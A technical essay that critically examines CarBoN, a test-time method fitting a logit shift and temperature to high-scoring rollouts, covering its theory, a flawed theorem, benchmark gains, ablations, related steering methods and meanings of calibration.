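The next table works through one such step for the three-token vocabulary used earlier and a two-number hidden state. The rows of $W$ are invented, and so is the split among the eight selected rollouts, five of which have "2" at the position in question and three of which have "7". The temperature and step size are both 1.

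| Token | Row of W | Model's probability | Share in selected rollouts | Difference | Change in logit | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "7" | (1, 0) | 67% | 37.5% | −0.290 | −0.290 | 53% |
| "2" | (0, 1) | 24% | 62.5% | +0.380 | +0.335 | 36% |
| "4" | (0, 0.5) | 9% | 0% | −0.090 | +0.168 | 11% |

The vector δ is $W^\top(f - \bar p)$. Its first component is −0.290, from "7" alone, and its second is 0.380 − 0.5 × 0.090 = 0.335. Multiplying $W$ by δ gives the changes in the logits, which reduce the average loss from 1.03 to 0.88. But "4" becomes more likely, even though none of the selected rollouts used it, because its row of $W$ points the same way as the row for "2". Further steps would correct this and then overcorrect it. No finite δ gives "4" a probability of zero, so an unrestrained fit would keep lowering its logit indefinitely on the evidence of eight samples.

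If the program chose its eight rollouts at random instead of by score, the difference between $f$ and $\bar p$ would average to zero over many random selections, because the model drew every token from the same probabilities that the gradient subtracts. Any systematic direction in the gradient at the start of the fit must therefore come from the selection by score. This holds only because T starts at 0.8, the temperature of the first batch. With a different starting value, the fit would begin by correcting the mismatch between the two temperatures.

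In a single lottery, however, the difference is never exactly zero. If the eight rollouts contain 2,400 tokens and the model expected a certain token 24 times, it could easily occur 19 or 29 times by chance. The fit cannot separate these chance deviations from the effect of selection. AdamW makes this somewhat worse than plain gradient descent would, because its first step moves every component of δ by the same amount, even those with a weak, noisy gradient.

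The derivative for the temperature has a similar form:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial T} = \frac{1}{T^2}\Big(\text{average of } u_y - \text{average of } \textstyle\sum_j p_j u_j\Big)$$

If the tokens in the selected rollouts have higher logits than the model's own draws have on average, the temperature T falls and sampling becomes more conservative. T rises if the selected rollouts contain unlikely tokens more often than the model's draws do.

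### One shift for every position

CarBoN fits its correction $\delta$ in the space of hidden states, which takes 2,048 numbers for Llama-3.2-1B. A separate correction for each token in the vocabulary would take 128,256, most of them for tokens that never occur in the eight selected rollouts. Fitting these separately could only lower the logits of the absent tokens, each in proportion to the probability that the model had given it. Because $\delta$ acts on the logits through $W$, evidence about one token also changes the logits of tokens that the model treats as similar. $W\delta$ is still a fixed bias on the logits, but it is restricted to a small subspace of all possible biases. Other methods also fit such a vector, including SLOT, which does so without any reward.

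The vector δ is easy to interpret because no later layer transforms it. The product of a token's row in the output matrix with δ is exactly the change in that token's logit before the division by T. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) interprets trained vectors in a similar way, computing the cosine similarity between each vector and each row of the output matrix to find the tokens the vector favours. This is only a rough guide for vectors added in the middle of a network, because later layers transform them further.

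The main weakness is that $W\delta$ is the same at every position. In the divisors example, the model has to write "7" as a prime factor and "2" as its exponent. The single step in the table above raises the logit of "2" by 0.625 relative to that of "7", which would help at the exponent but would also apply where "7" is right. If the model favours "7" over "2" by 99 to 1 there, the shift reduces the odds to about 53 to 1 and raises the chance of an error from 1% to 1.9%. A constant correction is tolerable because a shift has much less effect where the model is nearly certain than where it is undecided.

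A constant shift also cannot express a rule such as "write 2 after this symbol and 7 after that one". If the model underpredicts a token at one position and overpredicts it by the same amount at another, the two differences cancel in $f - \bar p$, so neither affects the starting gradient. Many mathematical errors are of this kind. For example, a 300-token solution that drops a minus sign halfway through may have almost the same token counts as one that keeps it. δ can pick up features that recur throughout a solution, such as its notation or layout, and choices at a few places where the model is very unsure.

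In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a single vector, added to the output of the last layer, on mathematics problems whose answers a program could check. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the vector closed more than half of the gap between the base model and full training, averaged over six benchmarks. Most of this gain came from making one token, "To", much more likely, mainly as the first word of the solution. Appending "To" to every prompt raised the base model's accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain.

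On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the vector closed only a modest part of the gap, and its main effect was to make solutions begin with "Step". When the model always took the most likely token, appending "Step" to the prompt worked better than the vector. Sinii and colleagues suggest that this is because the vector cannot depend on position, so it also disturbs the later text. They trained one vector for all questions using known answers, while CarBoN fits a new one for each question from scores, so δ could in principle carry information about the particular problem. Still, the result suggests that a better opening may account for much of a gain in accuracy, so the gain alone doesn't show that the model reasons better at each step.

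### One round of the cross-entropy method

Steps 1 to 4 of CarBoN follow the same pattern as the cross-entropy method, which Reuven Rubinstein devised in 1997 to estimate the probabilities of rare events and later adapted to optimisation (de Boer, Kroese and colleagues, 2005, *A Tutorial on the Cross-Entropy Method*). Each round draws samples from a distribution with adjustable parameters, keeps the best-scoring fraction, and fits the parameters to these elite samples by maximum likelihood. The next round samples from the fitted distribution.

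Their tutorial also explains why maximum likelihood is the natural choice. Let $E$ be the set of answers that score above the threshold, and $p_E$ the current distribution restricted to $E$ and rescaled. Maximising the likelihood of the elite samples approximately minimises $\mathrm{KL}(p_E\,\|\,p')$ over the available distributions $p'$. CarBoN therefore implicitly targets the base model's distribution at temperature 0.8, restricted to the top-scoring quarter of its answers. A tilted distribution with a reward of 1 above the threshold and 0 below it approaches this target as $\beta$ approaches zero. The threshold adapts to each question, and score differences among the answers above it do not affect the target.

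CarBoN's divergence also reverses the arguments of $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q^*)$, the divergence that reinforcement learning reduces. It becomes very large if the fitted model gives almost no probability to something in the elite set, so the fit has to cover all eight selected rollouts, good or bad, and cannot concentrate on the best one.

If the fit reached this target exactly, every rollout in the second batch would come from the base model's top quarter. A program that keeps only the highest score would do about as well with N/2 such rollouts as with 2N ordinary ones. Including the N/2 ordinary rollouts in the first batch, the N rollouts would match about 2.5N ordinary ones.

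In a toy example from de Boer and colleagues, a program has to find a hidden string of ten binary digits, 1111100000, when its only feedback is the number of digits that match. It starts with a probability of one half for a 1 in each place, draws 50 strings, and keeps the best five. After one round, the probabilities of a 1 in the first five places were 0.60, 0.40, 0.80, 0.40 and 1.00. Two of them had moved in the wrong direction, but the chance of drawing the correct string rose from about 0.1% to 3.7%. Two more rounds corrected the errors and raised that chance to 100%. CarBoN performs only one round, so it keeps any errors that round makes.

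The tutorial's advice on sample sizes also casts doubt on how precisely CarBoN can estimate δ. The tutorial recommends more samples than parameters, five to ten times as many for one class of problems, and elite fractions of around 1% for large problems. At N = 64, CarBoN fits 2,049 parameters with 32 samples and keeps 25% of those samples, since 1% would be less than one rollout. Each rollout contains hundreds of tokens, so the shortage of data is less severe than these counts suggest. But the tokens within a rollout depend on one another, and a single score for the whole rollout determines whether they are kept.

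Users of the cross-entropy method often guard against poor estimates by moving the parameters only part of the way to their new values. De Boer and colleagues found that giving the new values a weight between 0.4 and 0.9 worked best. *Information-Geometric Optimization Algorithms* (2011) points out that the result of this averaging depends on the parametrisation, and that averaging the old and new likelihoods before maximising avoids the problem. CarBoN's limit of 100 small steps serves the same purpose as this smoothing, and its result also depends on the parametrisation because the components of δ have no natural scale.

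The method has a guarantee that neither version of the CarBoN paper uses. Akimoto and Ollivier (2012), in *Objective Improvement in Information-Geometric Optimization*, proved that, with unlimited samples, a step of this kind never worsens the score at the chosen quantile. The central argument is short and also covers CarBoN's family of distributions. Let $q = p(E)$ be the base probability of the elite set, here one quarter, and suppose that the fit raises the average log-probability of elite answers by $\Delta$ nats per answer. Then

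$$\Delta = \sum_{y\in E}\frac{p(y)}{q}\log\frac{p'(y)}{p(y)} \;\le\; \log\sum_{y\in E}\frac{p'(y)}{q} = \log\frac{p'(E)}{q}$$

because an average of logarithms never exceeds the logarithm of the average. Hence $p'(E) \ge q\,e^{\Delta}$. A gain of 0.5 nats per answer, which for an answer of 300 tokens is less than 0.002 nats per token, would guarantee that at least 41% of new rollouts score in the old top quarter.

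However, $\Delta$ is an average over all the top-quarter answers the model could give, not just the eight that the program drew. A vector with 2,048 components can fit those eight rollouts considerably better without improving the fit to the rest. The inequality also covers only scores, so the new high-scoring answers may still be wrong.

Developers run the same loop on a larger scale when they train models. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes STaR, ReST and ReST-EM, training methods in which a model generates answers, a filter removes the poor ones, and the model trains on the rest. These methods fit the weights to a reward-weighted distribution with the same cross-entropy loss. They are stable because they discard bad answers instead of lowering their probability, a process that could continue without limit. CarBoN is stable for the same reason, but it does not use the low-scoring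 three quarters of the first batch when it fits δ.

### What the theorems establish

The first version of the CarBoN paper contains a lemma about the fit and a theorem about the reward. The lemma shows that, unless the gradient is zero at the start, some choice of δ and T gives the selected rollouts a lower loss than no correction. The lemma is true but is weak evidence for the method, because it would apply equally to eight rollouts chosen at random, which would also differ slightly from the model's predictions.

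The theorem supposes that one answer $y^*$ has a strictly higher reward than any other, and that calibration has made it more likely. Let $p$ be its probability, $r^*$ its reward, and $r_2$ the second-highest reward. The paper offers

$$r^* - (1-p)^n\,(r^* - r_2)$$

as a lower bound on the expected best reward among $n$ rollouts, and shows that it rises with $p$. The assumption already contains most of what one would want to prove, since a lower loss on the selected rollouts does not imply that the best answer has become more likely.

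The proof also contains an error. With probability $(1-p)^n$ the best answer does not appear, and the highest reward among the $n$ rollouts is then *at most* $r_2$, so the expression is an upper bound. Suppose $n = 1$ and three answers have rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0. If calibration changes their probabilities from 10%, 90% and almost 0% to 20%, 0% and 80%, the expression rises from 0.91 to 0.92 while the expected reward falls from 0.91 to 0.20. Replacing $r_2$ with the lowest possible reward gives a lower bound that also rises with $p$. But in the example this bound rises from 0.1 to 0.2 while the expected reward falls, so even the corrected theorem does not show that calibration helps.

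The revision takes a better route, through correctness instead of reward. It starts from the assumption of verifier enrichment, which means that the rollouts selected by score are correct more often than ordinary ones. Let $c_0$ be the chance that a rollout from the base model is correct, $c_E$ the chance for a selected rollout, and $c'$ the chance for a rollout from the calibrated model. Enrichment says that $c_E > c_0$. Suppose also that the calibrated distribution is within $\varepsilon$ of the selected one in total variation, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of answers. The first result is then

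$$c' \ge c_E - \varepsilon$$

so calibration improves correctness whenever $\varepsilon$ is smaller than the enrichment, $c_E - c_0$. The proof is immediate, because the correct answers are one such set, and the two distributions can differ by at most $\varepsilon$ on it.

The second result turns this into a saving in rollouts. The chance that $n$ independent rollouts are all wrong is $(1-c)^n$, so obtaining at least one correct rollout with probability $1-\eta$ requires

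$$n \ge \frac{\log \eta}{\log(1-c)}$$

The right-hand side falls as $c$ rises. For a 95% chance of success, a model that is right 20% of the time needs 14 rollouts, and one that is right 25% of the time needs 11. CarBoN saves rollouts only in the second batch, because the uncalibrated model generates the first.

Both results are correct, and their assumptions are about the right things, but the condition on total variation is very demanding if it applies to whole answers. With a large first batch, the base model starts at a distance of 0.75 from its own top quarter, because three quarters of its answers lie outside it. If the base model is right 30% of the time and the selected rollouts 45%, the calibrated model must come within 0.15 of that top quarter. At least 85% of its answers would then have to score in the old top quarter, and neither version shows that 100 steps on a single vector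 can achieve this. The condition would be easier to meet if the distance were measured only on whether answers are right or wrong, but that would be little more than assuming the conclusion.

The condition is sufficient but far from necessary. A calibrated model that behaved like the base model 80% of the time and like the selected distribution the other 20% would be right 33% of the time instead of 30%, even though its distance of 0.60 would be well outside the guarantee. CarBoN can therefore work without meeting the revision's condition, in which case the theorem does not explain why it works.

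Enrichment can also fail on the questions where help would be most valuable. If the base model is right 2% of the time, a first batch of 32 rollouts contains no correct answer in 52% of cases. All eight selected rollouts are then wrong, and the fit makes the second batch resemble them. Success in the theorem means only that a correct rollout appears, but the user benefits only if the scorer also ranks that rollout, or the answer it shares with other rollouts, above the wrong ones.

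## How much does fitting the logits gain, and where does the gain come from?

CarBoN's theorems do not establish whether it helps in practice, so the evidence for that has to come from experiments. Tang and colleagues ran most of their experiments on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from the MATH collection, using four models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. They also tested two specialised mathematics models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, on the 30 problems of AIME-2024, a harder American competition. A process reward model with 7 billion parameters scored the rollouts.

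### The gains on MATH-500 and AIME

The revised paper reports averages over five runs. With weighted selection, which pools the scores of matching answers, CarBoN raised the accuracy of Llama-3.2-1B from 48.40% to 51.12% at N = 64. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B rose from 76.20% to 77.32% at N = 256. These gains equal about 14 and 6 more correct answers out of 500.

All accuracies in the first version of the paper are multiples of 0.2%, as expected from a single run on 500 problems. The table shows CarBoN's percentage-point gains over best-of-N in that version, under weighted selection and under the highest-score rule.

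| Model | Selection | N = 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | Weighted | +1.0 | +1.0 | +0.6 | +2.4 | +1.2 | +1.0 |
| | Highest score | −0.4 | +1.6 | +0.4 | −0.4 | +0.2 | +0.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Weighted | +0.8 | +0.8 | +1.2 | +0.6 | +1.4 | +1.2 |
| | Highest score | +0.2 | −0.2 | +1.0 | +1.4 | +1.2 | +1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Weighted | −1.4 | +2.4 | +0.4 | +0.4 | +1.4 | +2.2 |
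| | Highest score | −2.8 | −0.6 | −1.4 | +1.0 | +0.4 | +3.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Weighted | +0.6 | +0.6 | 0.0 | +1.6 | +0.8 | +1.0 |
| | Highest score | −0.6 | +0.4 | +2.0 | +1.8 | +2.6 | +2.6 |

CarBoN was ahead in 22 of the 24 comparisons under weighted selection, with an average gain of 1.0 points, and in 17 under the highest-score rule, with an average gain of 0.7 points. Most of the losses came at small budgets. At N = 8, the first batch has four rollouts and CarBoN keeps only one, so it fits the logits to a single solution. At N = 256, it fits them to 32 rollouts, and all four models gained under both rules.

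Many of the individual gains in the table could be due to chance. If exactly one of the two methods finds the right answer on one question in ten, the difference between them in a single run has a standard error of about 1.4 points, which is larger than most of the gains. Averaging five runs reduces the standard error to about 0.6 points. Under that assumption, the 2.72-point gain for Llama-3.2-1B is very unlikely to be luck, but the 1.12-point gain for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B is less certain. Winning 22 of 24 comparisons across models and budgets is also evidence of a real gain, though it is weaker evidence if the comparisons share rollouts.

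On AIME-2024, CarBoN never beat best-of-N by more than one problem. The 1.5-billion-parameter model solved seven problems instead of six at N = 128 and N = 256, and the 7-billion-parameter model solved one more at N = 32 and N = 256. The two methods tied in the other six comparisons. One problem is 3.3 percentage points, and results on this test fluctuate by more than that. In *SCATR*, Shyamal, Ekbote and colleagues (2026) trained a small scorer on three different samples of data, and its accuracy on the same 30 problems had a standard deviation of 4.5 points.

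The strongest models of 2026 solve nearly all problems like those in the two tests at the first attempt, so these benchmarks can only show whether calibration helps a weak model. Tang and colleagues point out that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with CarBoN reaches 77.2% at N = 64, just above the 77.0% of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. That is a lead of one problem, and CarBoN used 64 rollouts and a large scorer, while GPT-4o gave a single answer. Ordinary best-of-256 already reached 76.8%.

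### "Up to four times fewer rollouts"

The paper's main claim, that CarBoN can match best-of-N with as little as a quarter of the rollouts, comes from comparing CarBoN at N = 64 with best-of-N at N = 256. In the paper's first version, CarBoN's accuracy is 51.0% against 50.8% for best-of-N with Llama-3.2-1B, 62.4% against 62.2% with Qwen2.5-1.5B, and 77.2% against 76.8% with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. With Llama-3.2-3B, both methods reach 62.2%, although the paper reports this as a win for CarBoN. The claim therefore depends on margins of two problems or fewer.

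Such small margins can look like large savings because best-of-N has almost stopped improving at these budgets. Qwen2.5-1.5B solves only one more problem with 256 rollouts than with 64, so any method that gains one problem at N = 64 appears to save three quarters of the rollouts. Under the highest-score rule, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scores 71.0% with ordinary best-of-8 and 70.8% with ordinary best-of-256, so the same calculation would show a 97% saving without any change to the model.

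One can also predict the saving from how much more often calibrated rollouts are correct. The largest ratio that the revised paper measures is about 1.18. Suppose that 5% of the base model's rollouts for some question are correct, so that 5.9% of the calibrated ones are. If success means getting at least one correct rollout, each calibrated rollout is worth

$$\frac{\log(1-0.059)}{\log(1-0.05)} \approx 1.19$$

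ordinary ones. To match 256 ordinary rollouts, CarBoN could draw 128 ordinary ones and then 128/1.19, or about 108, calibrated ones. The total is 236, a saving of about 8%.

A fourfold saving would need far more. Of CarBoN's 64 rollouts, 32 are ordinary, so each of the other 32 would have to match seven ordinary ones. If an ordinary rollout is right 5% of the time, each of these would have to be right 30% of the time, or six times as often. Even a perfect fit could not achieve that, because CarBoN aims for the top-scoring quarter of the base model's answers, and correct answers can be at most four times as common there as they are overall.

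A small change in the rollouts can still have a large effect on accuracy under weighted selection, because the correct answer has to outscore every other answer. Suppose that 30% of the rollouts for a question reach the right answer and 32% reach the same wrong one, with equal scores on average. More rollouts only make the wrong answer more certain to be selected. If calibration multiplies the right answer's share by 1.18 in the second batch and shrinks all the others in proportion, the shares there become 35.4% and 29.5%. Over both batches, the right answer now leads by 32.7% to 30.8%. This could be how CarBoN rises above best-of-N's plateau, but it works only on questions that were nearly tied. Calibration can also turn a narrowly correct selection into a wrong one when the scorer gives the wrong answer higher scores.

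Counting rollouts also leaves out much of the difference in time and memory. A graphics processor generates many rollouts at once, so best-of-256 took Llama-3.2-1B 30.30 seconds, only about seven times as long as best-of-8. CarBoN took 82.15 seconds at N = 256. Across the four models it was 2.3 to 2.7 times slower than best-of-256, because it must finish and score one batch before starting the next, with 100 optimisation steps in between. Those steps use stored data, including logits that take up about 2.5 gigabytes for 32 rollouts of 300 tokens, with 128,256 logits per token at two bytes each.

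CarBoN compares better on speed when accuracy is similar. At N = 64, it was faster than best-of-256 for three of the four models, most clearly for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B (27.19 seconds against 46.22). It was slower for Llama-3.2-1B (34.47 seconds against 30.30). For Qwen2.5-1.5B, one of the three models where CarBoN was faster than best-of-256, best-of-128 was faster still (25.72 seconds against 31.54) and slightly more accurate (62.6% against 62.4%).

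### What the shift and the temperature contribute

Tang and colleagues also fitted the shift vector δ and the temperature T separately. With weighted selection, averaged over the six budgets in the first version, fitting δ alone gained 0.1 points for Llama-3.2-1B and 0.2 for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Fitting T alone lost about 0.1 points for each model. Fitting both together gained 1.2 points for Llama and 0.8 for Qwen.

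The paper concludes that the two parameters complement each other, but it is odd that two corrections with almost no effect separately gain about a point together. The contrast is sharper under the highest-score rule, where the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B at N = 256 was 70.8% with no correction, with δ alone, and with T alone, but 73.4% with both. A lower T enlarges the effect of δ, because $W\delta$ is added before dividing by T. However, the fit can move T by only about 0.1 from its starting value of 0.8, so the enlargement is at most about one seventh, and some of the apparent interaction may be luck.

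Tang and colleagues averaged the fitted temperature over each of MATH-500's five difficulty levels and found that it rose from the easiest level to the hardest for all four models. They report a rank correlation of 0.999 with a p-value below 0.00001. That p-value is too small for five pairs of numbers, because five items in random order are perfectly sorted, upwards or downwards, one time in 60.

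Their explanation is that the high-scoring rollouts for hard questions are more varied, and the fit reproduces that variety. But the base model's distribution is also more spread out on hard questions, and T changes only when the selected rollouts differ from what that distribution predicts. It seems more likely that conventional solutions made of likely tokens score higher on easy questions, which lowers T, but score no higher than others on hard questions.

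T also rose with N, even though CarBoN targets the top quarter of answers at every budget. The low T at small N may be a symptom of overfitting, because a fit with many parameters and little data tends to be overconfident, which here would appear as a low temperature. More rollouts would reduce the overfitting and let T rise.

The shift vector made the model write more like its selected rollouts. In a test with 32 selected rollouts per question, 55.9% of the distinct tokens in the calibrated text also appeared in those rollouts, compared with 51.5% without calibration. The calibrated text covered slightly less of the rollouts' vocabulary, 88.0% compared with 89.2%. Its vocabulary was therefore narrower and closer to that of the high-scoring solutions. The fit directly encourages this, so the change is weak evidence that the reasoning improved.

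Tang and colleagues obtained similar gains when they added calibration to beam search, which scores partial solutions after every step and continues only the most promising ones. Llama-3.2-1B gained between 1.2 and 2.0 points for N from 8 to 64, while Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B lost 0.4 points at N = 8 and gained 1.4 at N = 64. Beam search itself made a much larger difference than calibration. Without calibration, Llama-3.2-1B reached 56.0% with beam search at N = 8, compared with 51.8% with CarBoN at N = 256. However, beam search calls the scorer repeatedly for each solution, so two methods with the same N can use different amounts of compute.

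### Gains with a random ranking

A test in the revised paper makes it harder to tell where the gains come from. Tang and colleagues corrupted the scorer's ranking of the rollouts to see how much calibration depends on it. With a completely random ranking, the mean gain was still positive, between 0.44 and 1.30 points in one set of comparisons and between 0.08 and 0.18 in another. The largest of these exceeds the average gain of 1.0 points with the real ranking in the first version's table.

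Under a random ranking, the fit uses an arbitrary sample of the model's own rollouts, with no information about which are better. The gains in this case must therefore come from something other than the scorer's judgement of the rollouts in the fit, and the same thing could account for part of the gain with the real ranking.

Noise could explain the gains. Those below 0.2 points are too small to distinguish from it. Even the larger ones are only weak evidence if they all use the same baseline runs, because a baseline that happened to come out low would make every comparison positive.

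Another explanation is sharpening, or concentrating probability on what the model already considers likely. Even when the rollouts are selected at random, the fit tends to lower the probability of tokens that don't appear in them, much like the common practice of cutting off the least likely candidates at each position. This could help a small model that sometimes goes wrong after an unlikely token. Tang and colleagues also found, when searching over temperatures, that Llama-3.2-1B was generally more accurate at lower temperatures, up to a point. But fitting T alone gained nothing, so any useful sharpening must come from δ or from the two together.

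Some of the gain could also come from agreement among the samples. If most rollouts for a question use the same method, a random selection of them will too, and δ will make that method more common in the second batch. When the majority is right, this improves the average rollout. But it cannot explain gains under weighted selection at large N, because the leading answer would have won without becoming more common.

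Some of the gain may also come from formatting, and a simpler method provides direct evidence for this. In *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias*, Cohen, Samanta and colleagues (2026) used known answers to fit a single set of additions to the logits, which they applied to every question. The accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B on 5,000 MATH problems rose from 30.30% to 33.14%, a gain of 2.84 points, slightly larger than CarBoN's 2.72 points on Llama-3.2-1B. Because all questions share the same bias, it cannot contain the solution to any of them. It mainly promoted layout, mathematical delimiters, common openings, digits and a string that ends the answer, and it suppressed tokens that restate the question or lead into a tutorial.

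The grader in that experiment marks any answer it cannot extract as wrong, so a model can gain accuracy just by finishing its response and putting the answer in the expected place. CarBoN's high-scoring rollouts probably also tend to be complete and well formatted, and δ could improve accuracy by making those traits more common.

A few control runs would separate these explanations:

- Fit δ to the lowest-scoring quarter of the rollouts. If accuracy still rises, the scorer's preferences are not responsible.
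- Use the δ from one question on a different one. Any gain that survives must come from formatting or other general habits.
- Choose the baseline's temperature separately for each N. Tang and colleagues kept it at 0.8, although their own search found that small budgets favour lower temperatures and larger budgets higher ones.
- Fit δ to rollouts that share the most common answer, ignoring the scores. This would measure how much comes from agreement alone.

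Each control would need its own repeated baseline runs because the effects are about one point. Reporting the accuracy of individual rollouts in the second batch would also help, since it would show the effect of calibration before the selection rule is applied.

### Other models and related methods

No independent group appears to have repeated the CarBoN experiments. The closest comparison is with MISVO, a related method from *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (Entesari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Like CarBoN, MISVO fits its vectors for each question and adds them at the same point, but it uses a different vector at each position. It also runs 16 or 32 rounds instead of one, and each round moves the vectors towards higher reward while penalising departures from the base model.

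Entesari and colleagues compared fitting the logits with best-of-N on 120 Python programming problems, with the same number of rollouts for each method. Fitting the logits raised the percentage of unit tests passed from 70.3 to 73.9 for a 1.2-billion-parameter model and from 73.9 to 76.1 for a 4-billion-parameter one. For Llama-3-8B, both methods scored 73.3, even with 1,024 rollouts per problem. This is weak evidence that the benefit shrinks with model size, because there were only three models and they came from different families. The averages also come from three runs, with standard deviations of up to 2.7 points.

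The programming test removes one of the main difficulties that CarBoN faces, which is recognising a good output from an imperfect score. The reward is the fraction of unit tests that a program passes, and the same tests determine the final grade, so the scorer cannot be wrong and the method only has to find a good program. This setup requires the user to have the tests.

On open-ended requests scored by a small reward model, MISVO beat best-of-N for all four models tested, the largest of which has 14 billion parameters. However, the same reward model both guided the steering and graded the results, so these gains show only that steering raises the score it is optimised for. MISVO also departed far from the base model. On 100 requests to the 1.2-billion-parameter model, its average reward was 9.60, against 8.89 for best-of-256. Its KL divergence, measured on text that the base model had written,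 was 47.5 nats, against at most 4.55 for best-of-256. When Entesari and colleagues instead penalised the length of the vectors, the divergence fell to 0.92 nats, but the reward fell to 8.39, below that of best-of-N.

Improving the scorer can raise accuracy as much as changing the sampling. Shyamal and colleagues left the sampling unchanged and trained a small network to score each finished rollout from the base model's hidden state at the last token. With 16 rollouts from Qwen2.5-14B, their scorer reached 80.4% on MATH-500, compared with 79.2% for a 1.5-billion-parameter process reward model. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, it beat the best rule based on the model's own confidence by 6.3 points on MATH-500. Training the scorer requires rollouts marked as right or wrong, which CarBoN does not need for its fit. But the scorer works on models several times larger than any in the CarBoN experiments and adds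 almost no time per answer.

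## What does calibration mean once the target is reward?

The CarBoN experiments measure how often the selected answer is right. A user may also want to know how much to trust a particular answer, which is what calibration usually concerns. Researchers now use the word in at least three other senses, and a method can do well in one of them and badly in another.

### Confidence that matches accuracy

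A model is calibrated in the usual sense, also called confidence calibration, if its confidence agrees with how often it is right. Of the answers it gives with 70% confidence, about 70% should be correct. The most common measure of failure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, one sorts $n$ answers into bins by confidence and averages the gaps between accuracy and confidence, weighting each bin $B_m$ by the number of answers in it:

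$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\,\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\,\big|$$

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, reported that neural networks were becoming less well calibrated even as they made fewer errors. They found that the simplest remedy, temperature scaling, was often the most effective. This method adjusts only the temperature $T$, choosing the value that maximises the likelihood of the correct answers on held-out labelled data (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021, *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*).

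The table shows an invented model that answers 300 yes-or-no questions, 100 at each of three levels of certainty.

| Gap between the two logits | Confidence | Correct | Confidence at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 98.2% | 88% | 88.1% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 73% | 73.1% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 62% | 62.2% |

The model is overconfident at every level, with an ECE of 12.1 percentage points. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 2, almost exactly the maximum-likelihood value, reduces the ECE to 0.1 points. Accuracy stays at 74.3% because the temperature doesn't change which of the two logits is larger. A single temperature seldom fits real data this well. *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks* (2023) describes temperature scaling as a special case of methods that multiply the logits by a vector or matrix.

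Confidence scores can have a low ECE and still not help anyone decide which answers to check. If the model gave all 300 answers a confidence of 74.3%, equal to its accuracy, its ECE would be zero, but the scores wouldn't distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. Researchers therefore also report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 on average for random scores and 1 when every correct answer has higher confidence than every wrong one.

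### The same adjustment, fitted to different data

CarBoN also leaves the network's weights unchanged and fits its temperature and shift vector by maximum likelihood. The resemblance reflects earlier work by two of its creators, Tang and Chen, on Neural Clamping, which calibrates confidence by combining a temperature with a learned change to the network's input. But Tang and colleagues state that "calibration" means something different in their new method.

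The difference comes from the data, because maximum likelihood pulls a model towards whatever distribution produced the examples. Temperature scaling uses many questions with their correct answers, so it pulls confidence towards the observed rate of success. CarBoN uses the highest-scoring rollouts for a single question, so it pulls the model towards outputs the scorer rates highly. If all eight selected rollouts reach the same answer, the fit makes the steps leading to that answer more likely. It would do so even if answers of this kind were right only 60% of the time, because that rate can't be determined from the eight rollouts.

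An engineer who applies temperature scaling to a classifier wants its decisions to stay the same, but CarBoN is useful only if it changes the model's answers.

### Calibrated scores and calibrated rewards

One can also calibrate the scorer. A process reward model is usually meant to estimate the probability that a partly written solution will end in a correct answer. Its developers obtain training data by having some model finish each partial solution many times and counting the successes. The score therefore depends on which model did the finishing. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, split the error in a score $r$ into two parts:

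$$r - q_2 = (r - q_1) + (q_1 - q_2)$$

Here $q_1$ is the chance of success if the model that generated the training data continues the solution, and $q_2$ is the chance if the model now being sampled continues it. Suppose the first model is strong and would succeed from a given partial solution 80% of the time, while the second is weak and would succeed 40% of the time. A scorer that has learned the strong model's chances perfectly will overestimate the weak model's chance of success by 40 percentage points.

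Qiao and colleagues tested this by having a two-billion-parameter vision-language model finish each partial solution 16 times. The scores were too high on average, and more so on unfamiliar problems. To address this, they train several scorers and combine them, giving more weight to those that are reliable on similar problems and to those that give lower scores. To favor lower scores, they multiply each scorer's weight by $e^{-r/\beta}$, the usual exponential tilt with its sign reversed.

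The mismatch matters less for CarBoN, which uses the score of the last step. A final answer is right or wrong whichever model wrote it, so $q_1 = q_2$ and only the scorer's own error remains. The mismatch can still affect methods that score unfinished text.

*InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives "calibrated reward" another meaning: the percentile of an answer's reward among the rewards of the base model's answers to the same question. In the four-answer example from earlier, with a tie counted as half a win, D gets 0.975, B 0.80, C 0.575 and A 0.25. Like best-of-N, this method uses only the order of the rewards, which helps when a scorer ranks answers well but its numbers have no fixed meaning. *InfAlign* then transforms these values and uses them to train models whose outputs will go through best-of-N or a similar procedure.

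A calibrated reward in this sense contains no information about correctness. Its average over the base model's answers is one half on every question, including questions the model never gets right. D gets 0.975 even if it is wrong.

### Sampled answers as a measure of confidence

A language model can write the same answer in many ways, so the probability of any one text is a poor measure of the model's confidence in the answer. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 responses to each question at temperature 1 and grouped them by meaning. They took the share of the most common answer as the model's confidence and checked whether that answer was right. A model is semantically calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right.

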